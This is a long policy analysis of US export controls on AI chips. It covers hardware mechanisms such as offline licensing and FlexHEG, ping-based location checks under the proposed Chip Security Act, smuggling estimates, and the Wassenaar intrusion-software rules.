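In one of seven questions at the end of its October 2023 chip rule, BIS asked for "technical solutions" that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of AI chips to train large models "with capabilities of concern". It could then exempt chips with such a limit from 3A090 and 4A090, the export control entries for fast chips and for the computers that contain them. Companies and researchers had until December 18 to send in designs that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, timing and customer demand.

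In an example BIS gave, a company could sell up to 256 AI chips as one product. The connections inside the product would be fast, but its link to the outside would carry no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would identify one another with digital signatures, using keys stored in a tamperproof part of each chip.

The slow link matters because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, across several of these products. Each product would take 200 seconds to send a full update of 200 gigabytes, and the usual training method needs an update at every step. The company could still train smaller models at full speed. Developers of the most advanced models often use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying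 Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

BIS's question mentioned exemptions only from 3A090 and 4A090, but a fast chip with strong security features often falls under 5A002.z, which applies the same controls. To exempt such a chip, BIS would have to add the exemption to the .z paragraphs too.

### RAND's answer and what followed

RAND, an American research organization, studied the question in a January 2024 paper. The paper's subtitle, given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, repeats BIS's phrase about exempting items from the two entries. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues examined which export-control goals mechanisms that limit a chip's use could serve, how attackers might defeat them and what protection they would need. They proposed two mechanisms, fixed sets and offline licensing.

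In a fixed set, which is close to BIS's example, the manufacturer assembles chips into a unit and authorizes each to connect only with the others in it. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe several weaknesses. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner needs a secure way to replace them. An attacker who compromised a few devices could use them as a bridge to pass updates between sets, without breaking into every chip. New training methods also need less communication between sites, so a slow link is less of an obstacle.

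BIS came closest to an exemption in January 2025, when it created a special authorization for data centers under the AI Diffusion Rule. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country, and could do so with a location check based on response times. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, calls this the most concrete case of BIS linking export terms to a chip's security. But in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. BIS's January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China also makes no allowance for technical limits in the chip.

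Burga wanted BIS to go further by tightening the rules for ordinary chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies in many countries could each receive up to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without an individual license. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security. BIS has since deleted the license exception that set the limit, so the proposal would need a new legal basis.

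BIS has rewarded security before. In 2016 it exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if the encryption met strict requirements, and large cloud companies now advertise services that qualify. The comparison has limits, because encryption protects data from outsiders, whereas a self-limiting chip has to resist tampering by its owner.

### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing makes an AI chip stop working unless it has a recent signed permission. This operating license is a small computer file, separate from the export license that BIS issues. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each license names one chip, has its own number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip goes through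 these steps:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the license passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter. Otherwise it does no computing.
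4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. A stolen chip would therefore stop within about a week, unless the thief also had unused licenses for it. If an inspector found chips missing from a data center, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them.

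The chip has to record used licenses where its owner can't erase them. One option is tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 100 fuses would last a little over two years. Regulators could issue longer licenses to save fuses, but stolen chips would then work longer. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

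The H100 already checks its firmware's signature and blocks the installation of older versions. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that manufacturers could deploy the system within a year. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Intel already sells processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a license.

A firmware update can't fix weaknesses in the hardware. For example, an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept altered firmware by briefly disturbing its voltage as it checks the signature, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). This requires physical access to each chip, so it is less of a threat when regulators are worried about 10,000 chips than when they are worried about ten.

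A later version would build the licensing into the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Petrie's proposal to spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check the license and could switch off essential circuits. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up to about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Disabling a single block would not defeat the system, but the blocks would have no protective casing.

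### How FlexHEG works

Offline licensing can turn a chip off, but it does not show the regulator what the chip was computing. A design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let outsiders check this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder.

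The AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that goes in or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt and sign it. Suppose a developer promises to train a model with no more than a set amount of computing. The guarantee processors in its data center count the operations on their own chips, combine their totals over encrypted links and sign a statement that the training stayed within the limit. An outsider can verify the statement without seeing the model or the exact total. The developer could also have the processors stop any training run that reaches the limit.

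If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the chips' secret keys. It can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne say that visible signs of tampering are enough for verifying past work, because inspectors can find the opened enclosures. The destructive response is needed to ensure that future work follows the rules, since the owner could otherwise break the seal and keep using the chips without following them.

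The rules can change as AI develops. Depending on the setup, the chip's owner might approve changes alone, or a group of states might have to agree. The guarantee processor could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if one didn't arrive.

Building FlexHEG into new chips would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that these chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work. Adding a guarantee processor to existing hardware, perhaps in place of the network card, would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering, including the FlexHEG design, as needing research and development, the category for mechanisms without working prototypes. No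 published work had established how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

### Classifying a guarantee processor

The classification below is an analysis, not an official ruling. The Bureau of Industry and Security issues a formal classification only after reviewing a completed application with the relevant facts and documents.

Suppose an American company sells a guarantee processor only to data centers, which attach it to AI chips they already own. The processor signs statements about the AI chip's work and uses 256-bit AES to encrypt its stored records and its links to other guarantee processors.

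If the processor only signed statements, 5A002.a would not cover it. Its encryption very probably brings it under the entry, because the encryption keeps data secret, uses keys far longer than 56 bits and works as soon as the processor arrives. The processor is also a listed kind of item, either as a security device or, if it replaces a network card, as networking equipment. The mass-market route is unlikely to be open to a component that only data centers buy.

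On its own, the processor is too slow to reach the AI chip thresholds, so it would be an ordinary 5A002 item. The company could export it under License Exception ENC after filing a classification request, but would have to wait 30 days before shipping to buyers outside closely allied countries. If the company instead sealed it in an enclosure with an H200, the whole unit would fall under 5A002.z and need a license wherever the H200 does.

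Some design choices could lead to stricter treatment.

| Feature | Why a designer might want it | Likely effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography that the user can easily change | To replace a broken cipher quickly | Sales reports twice a year, and a license for government buyers outside the close allies |
| Unpublished protocols | To give attackers less to study | ENC probably covers the related know-how only for buyers in close allies |
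| Design for a government customer | To meet a ministry's own security standards | A license for government buyers outside the close allies, or munitions controls if the design is for military or intelligence use |
| Encrypted links between chips | To protect model weights and control which chips work together | Little change within one building, but possible limits on government buyers if the links connect distant sites |

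Whether the user can change the cryptography depends on who approves updates. FlexHEG's designers want the guarantee processor to run general-purpose code so that its rules can change. If the manufacturer or a group of states must sign every update, the user can't easily replace the cipher. If the owner can install any code, BIS might well apply the stricter terms. A designer could avoid this by fixing the cipher in hardware and letting the owner change only the rules.

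Unpublished protocols should not be a problem for FlexHEG, because its designers want everything to be open source. Publishing the design would also take much of the know-how outside the export regulations, although the processor itself would still be listed.

The slow outside link in BIS's 2023 example would carry up to 8,000 megabits per second, 32 times the threshold in ENC's rule on long-distance encryption. A guarantee processor that encrypted such a link between two cities could therefore face limits on sales to some government buyers. Those limits probably would not apply to a processor that only linked chips in the same room.

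Encryption can also make a fixed set harder to export. In BIS's example, the chips only sign messages to one another. This counts as authentication, so it would not bring them under 5A002.a. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips because they expect occasional identity checks alone to be less secure. Encryption would also help stop thieves from copying model weights, but it would probably bring the set under the encryption rules.

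The license files used in offline licensing might themselves be export-controlled. Under 5A002.b and 5D002.b, a file that activates listed encryption can be a listed item, and an operating license activates the whole chip, including any encryption in it. BIS would probably treat the license as permission to use a chip that already had encryption, rather than as a way of adding it. But a company that planned to send thousands of these files abroad every week should ask BIS first.

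### The case for easier exports

Export controls on AI chips mostly depend on who receives them, because officials can't see what a distant chip is doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this makes the controls broader than necessary and expensive to run. If a chip could prove its location, or that it had stayed within a limit, BIS could approve some sales that it now blocks. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a country that smugglers use as a route to China. Reliable location reports could let American companies keep selling there instead of losing the whole market.

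The alternatives also have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that removing most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue, and that separate deals with each country would require thousands of licensing decisions that the US government lacks the staff to make. The think tank CNAS (2024) said that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI could require intrusive surveillance.

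Self-limiting chips would also make the conditions of a sale easier to enforce afterward. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the US government will struggle to audit and enforce the conditions on H200 sales once the chips are in China. With offline licensing, a regulator could respond to a broken condition by withholding the next operating license. Under the current policy, it would have to discover the breach and then punish a company that may be beyond its reach.

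Another argument is that governments may need this technology at short notice. An exemption would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop it now, much as easier export terms encouraged AT&T to sell phones with the Clipper chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without such mechanisms, and that these chips will be harder to govern later. Ansari adds that the mechanisms depend on a few companies and countries dominating chip production, and that this dominance may end before the mechanisms are developed.

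### Could the chips withstand their owners?

The main technical objection is that the customer has the chip and may have a government's resources to attack it. In a critique of the RAND paper and a similar proposal, Rohlf (2024) argued that such a system would have to be nearly perfect. A single software flaw might unlock every chip of the same design, and a hostile owner would not want to install the fix. The system would also achieve little if buyers could get equally fast chips without it.

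Supporters can point to the success of similar features in existing products. An earlier report by CNAS (2024) noted that iPhones use them to block unauthorized apps, and that Google uses them to check chips in its data centers. Rohlf accepted that the iPhone's secure enclave had held up well, but expected states to spend far more on defeating an export control than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

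Petrie answers that a regulator needs to stop only the attacks that would work cheaply on thousands of chips. Ansari similarly argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Both replies are convincing for a company in a friendly country that admits inspectors and wants to keep buying chips, but much weaker for a state that refuses inspections and no longer cares about being caught. Burga accepts this and would not ease controls on exports to China or Russia, even for certified chips.

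### New points of attack and foreign distrust

The mechanisms also create new targets for attackers. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue operating licenses for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two out of three, so that a thief would need more than one key. But if a cyberattack took two of the three regulators offline, legitimate owners could not renew their licenses.

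False alarms could also be expensive. If each chip's tamper sensors gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year. This would be a nuisance if the chips only needed new keys, but a serious loss if each alarm destroyed a chip. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include keeping false alarms rare. They suggest that users might accept extra costs of 1% to 2% in ordinary cases and about 5% if regulations required the system.

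Foreign buyers may worry more about who controls the chip. A government could use the same mechanism to spy on a rival's research or shut down the rival's data centers during a dispute. FlexHEG's designers reply that anyone could inspect the open-source design for hidden functions. They would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

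This does more to address the fear of a secret off-switch than the fear of a known one. If a chip needs a new update every three months, whoever signs the updates can stop the chip by not signing one. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties choose who signs, from the owner alone to a group of states. But if the owner alone controls the rules, BIS has little reason to exempt the chip. If the US government controls them, a foreign buyer has good reason to look for another supplier. Shared control might satisfy both, but the governments would first have to agree on the rules and on who could change them.

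## Location checks as a condition of export: the Chip Security Act

The proposals made to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have eased export rules for chips with built-in limits. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would instead bar companies from exporting AI chips for data centers without a reliable way to check whether anyone had diverted them to a country such as China. A location check in the chip's firmware would be one way to comply, but methods that leave the chip unchanged would also qualify.

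### How a location check works

A phone can find its position from satellites, but satellite signals rarely reach a chip inside a data center, and the owner could feed the chip false ones. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which a seller of location technology helped to write, favors timing the chip's replies instead. The method is called ping-based location verification:

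1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
4. The server calculates the farthest the chip could be, given that no signal travels faster than light.

The calculation is:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

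Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a company has exported chips to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and the trusted server is about 30 kilometers away in Singapore. If a chip's reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers from the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or anywhere farther north in China.

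The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shanghai, but the decoy would have to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature. The decoy works only if the smuggler has extracted the chip's private key and put it in the decoy, so the check depends on how well the chip protects that key.

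A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, a range that includes both Johor and Shanghai. The chip may have moved, or the network may be busy. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and servers in several directions can narrow the area. Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out.

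### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defense bill. Both 2026 versions would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". The June text defines that as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names.

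The June text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip
- ping-based location checks that use secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can show, with "significant confidence", that nobody has diverted the chip

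The "attestations" in the bill's second option are statements made by a company, not generated by a chip. A US company that relies on them must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would suit an American cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia better than a chip company that sells to a Malaysian reseller.

Commerce decides which options to allow and can vary the requirements by region and company. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the March text, Rehman (2026) objects that audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can remove smuggled goods or bring back missing chips before they arrive. Rehman wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections. The bill would not prevent Commerce from requiring them.

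The bill would require the mechanism even for exports that don't need a license. Since BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a company can usually sell H200-class chips to an ordinary French company without a license under the chip controls. Under the June text, those chips would still need a mechanism, but chips that stay in the United States would not. The bill does not direct Commerce to impose the mechanism requirements on a company that only manufactures chips to another company's design, but Commerce could require that company to provide information about exported chips.

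### How the text changed

The first draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was much shorter and stricter. It required location verification for every covered chip before export and did not allow audits or company statements as alternatives. The table compares it with the two 2026 versions.

| Provision | May 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
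|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can show illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory within 180 days | Mandatory, with a final rule within one year | Commerce may require them |
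| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Although other changes weakened the bill, the March text broadened its reporting requirement. Under the 2025 draft, a license holder had to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. A chip that stopped responding might not have met that standard. Under the March text, exporters would have to report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still failed to confirm that nobody had diverted a chip, so a smuggler could not avoid a report by unplugging the chip. But that rule could produce many false alarms, because chips fail and networks go down. If 1% of a company's 100,000 chips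 were not responding after the repair period, it would have to report 1,000 chips. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

The list of covered products also changed. The 2025 draft named 3A090 and 4A090, the entries for fast chips and the computers that contain them, and two .z paragraphs for other chips and computers. It did not name 5A002.z, which probably covers an H200 because of the chip's encryption. The draft also covered "substantially similar" entries, but a company could have argued that an encryption entry was not substantially similar. The June text names 5A002.z and the related .z paragraphs. It excludes ordinary server processors, network switch chips and products not designed or marketed for data centers.

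Both texts require a study of ways to prevent tampering, with an estimate of what it would cost an attacker to defeat each method at scale. The 2025 draft also required Commerce to study "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. The June text mentions neither, though Commerce could still study them under a clause on other methods of preventing unauthorized use. A design such as FlexHEG, which verifies a chip's work, would have had a clearer path to adoption under the 2025 draft.

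The later deadlines are long for a fast-moving industry. If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have until July 29, 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress, until late September to propose rules and until the end of the year to finish them. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

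Like the proposals for self-limiting chips, the bill links security to easier exports, though only weakly. Commerce must report any recommendations for "more flexibility" in where companies may send chips with a security mechanism, but it does not have to relax any rule.

### Where the bill stands

A House committee advanced the Chip Security Act by a vote of 42-0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

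Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July they sought to add it along with two other export control measures, a plan Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support chip tracking has, because most Democrats voted no to protest the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

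On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the three chip measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on it that week, but the Senate would also have to pass it and the president sign it, so no location check was mandatory as of December 8.

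The June wording may have changed during the negotiations. Negotiators softened at least one of the other two measures, the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Faisal describes the tracking requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies could still choose between methods. The same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a license for remote access to AI chips.

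### How many chips smugglers move

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but nobody knows what share of the trade investigators have found. If investigators had found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling was hidden and 500,000 if 90% was hidden.

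Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China.

The supply chain for AI chips makes smuggling easier. American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but foreign factories make them, so many never pass through US customs. A chip may then go from a server manufacturer to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them could divert it. BIS looks for diversion through trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad.

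### What location checks can and cannot detect

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares seven ways to check where chips are: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network structure or signal timing (ping checks). Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four of the report's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

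The researchers then compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with varying assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is fairly strong evidence about cost because it held in every scenario. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise cautions that ping checks have serious limitations. CSET recommends letting companies use either method at first, with inspections as a useful follow-up when a ping check raises suspicion.

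This standard is stricter than the bill's. The June text accepts inventories and company statements, but CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough. If Commerce allowed every option in the bill, many companies might choose one that a dishonest buyer could defeat.

Location checks mainly help by producing leads. BIS has few inspectors, and they could use a list of chips that had been responding from Johor and then stopped to decide where to look. The checks also make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers have to defeat them, though Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, a group lobbying for the bill, describes the bill's measures as ways to "detect and prevent" smuggling. "Detect" is more accurate than "prevent", because a chip that fails a ping check keeps working and may be in a Chinese data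 center for good by the time BIS investigates.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Johor over the internet, and the chips would still pass every check. A check with a margin of error of hundreds of kilometers could not show whether an approved buyer in Beijing had passed its H200s to a military laboratory across the city. BIS handles these risks through its rules on remote access and end users.

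### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, gave a different account in November, saying that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

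Foster's account is secondhand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it is plausible because the method needs only a signature, a clock and a network connection, and chips such as the H200 can already sign statements about themselves. Foster and the association could both be right. Nvidia may be able to add a ping check to its newest chips, while a smaller company might struggle to do so within a year or to set up trusted servers near every customer.

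The bill's wording also addresses part of the objection. Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law, and a company whose chips could not respond to pings might be able to use audits instead. The June text rules out interpreting the bill as requiring changes to a chip's hardware for location checks.

Evidence from chips in commercial use is only starting to appear. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The requirement should show whether tracking works across many large data centers. It is a weaker test of security, because customers who agree to install the software are not the ones most likely to attack it. A convincing test would be to give skilled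 attackers some chips and time to make the chips appear to be somewhere else.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has opposed hidden controls in its chips with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Opponents of the bill argue that a location check would be one of these or lead to one. The argument matters commercially because Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

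The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", which overstates the text. Under the June text, nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. Geofencing here means making a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The bill therefore does not order Commerce to require such features, but it does not ban them either, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers.

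Still, a location check is very different from a kill switch. The chip responds to a server's query, but the response doesn't let the server read the customer's data or stop the chip. The offline licensing in Petrie's design would give a regulator far more power, because the chip would stop working when its license ran out.

Security is a more reasonable concern. Any function that answers messages from outside adds code that attackers can study for flaws, and a flaw in firmware could affect every chip of the same model. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every covered chip abroad. Foreign spies would want that record, much as Blaze expected them to want the Clipper chip's key database, although the chip record would not let them decrypt anyone's data. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

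Designers can reduce these risks by keeping the location function small, publishing its code and having it respond only to servers that can prove their identity. The June text requires Commerce to consider new vulnerabilities when it studies stronger mechanisms, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops requirements for them. The text does not require the same priorities for the first round of mechanisms, which would arrive sooner and probably affect more chips.

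### Is the check itself a controlled encryption item?

A ping check alone should not fall under the main encryption entry, 5A002.a, because a signed reply to a random number is authentication, which that entry does not cover. A fast chip that used cryptography only to answer pings would still fall under 3A090.

The check will usually run on a chip that is already classified under 5A002.z because it encrypts a customer's data. Adding the check would not change that classification or make the chip harder to export. It would not make the chip easier to export either, because the June text does not exempt chip security mechanisms from the encryption rules.

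The surrounding system is more likely to use encryption. A data center operator may not want outsiders to learn how many chips it has or when they are running, so a company might encrypt the replies and the reports it sends to Commerce. Because that encryption keeps data secret, it could bring the software under 5D002 if it uses a key of modern length. License Exception ENC would probably cover most exports of the software, after any required filing. A separate location tag attached to a server might avoid the entry under the exclusion for connected civil devices that encrypt only sensor data, if it met the other conditions.

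Updates for chips already abroad are the most awkward case. The bill covers transfers within a foreign country, so a Malaysian company reselling its H200s to a buyer in Malaysia might first need firmware with a location check. If the manufacturer sent only a small program that signed replies, the encryption rules would probably not apply. But manufacturers usually ship firmware as one package, and the rest of the package encrypts data. License Exception TSU covers updates that correct errors, so it might not cover a new location check. Unless ENC or another exception applied, the manufacturer might need a license to send the update that the law required. Commerce could avoid this by writing an exception for such updates into its final rule.

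## Security testing tools and the intrusion software rules

Testing whether a location check or a secure enclave works requires attacking it, often with the same kinds of tools that spies and criminals use. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added some of these tools to their dual-use list, mainly out of concern about commercial spyware and cyberattacks. The new entries also covered products that companies use to test their own defenses. The United States did not bring a narrower version of the entries into force until 2022.

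### What the 2013 entries cover

The Wassenaar definition of "intrusion software" has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Software designed to get past a phone's security and copy its messages would meet both parts.

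The list controls equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Slides by a British official in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) explain that intrusion software was left out because each instance is different and any infected device could be an export violation. If it were controlled, a traveler with an infected laptop might break the law without knowing it. The US list now has the controlled items under 4A005 (equipment), 4D004 (software) and 4E001.c (technology).

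A company may therefore need a license to export a program that launches exploits (code that takes advantage of particular flaws), but not to export an exploit itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that even an unpublished, ready-to-run exploit is outside 4D004. An exploit for military use, however, may be a munitions item.

The British slides give two examples of controlled items: commercial malware kits for police, and software for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to check its defenses. So by 2017, at least, officials regarded some defensive products as proper targets of the control. The examples of uncontrolled items include malware samples, open-source penetration tools and "bug bounty" reports, which researchers send to companies in return for a reward. Debuggers and tools for taking software apart do not count as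 intrusion software either.

### The American draft of 2015

In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring a license for these items for every destination except Canada. The draft treated "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as technology for developing intrusion software.

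That phrase alarmed security researchers. To convince a company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to explain how to exploit it, and the same explanation would help someone write an exploit. A researcher in Texas might have needed a license to send a German company the details of a flaw in its own product. Publishing the details would have avoided the need for a license, but careful researchers keep a flaw private until the company has fixed it.

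The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* lists penetration testing products and self-updating antivirus programs among the defensive tools at issue. BIS tried to reassure the industry with 32 answers to common questions, but these drew more objections. In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry representatives that the United States would not adopt the controls as they stood and would seek changes at Wassenaar.

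The British slides support the researchers' complaint about the wording. Both governments were working from the same Wassenaar text, but the British official considered bug bounty reports uncontrolled, while the American draft could have covered the most useful part of such a report.

### The exclusions of 2017

In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement published three changes. The entries for equipment and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of operating or communicating with it. A new note excluded programs that only install ordinary updates with the permission of a system's owner or administrator. A second note removed "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology.

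Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means giving the people handling an attack the information they need. The researcher in Texas can now explain the flaw to the German company without a license, and could do the same for a company in China. But the note covers only know-how, so it does not exempt a penetration tool that the researcher sends with the report.

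BIS put the revised entries into US law in an October 2021 rule that took effect on March 7, 2022, according to *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022). Exports to every destination except Canada still require a license by default, but a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), covers most of them and requires no filing.

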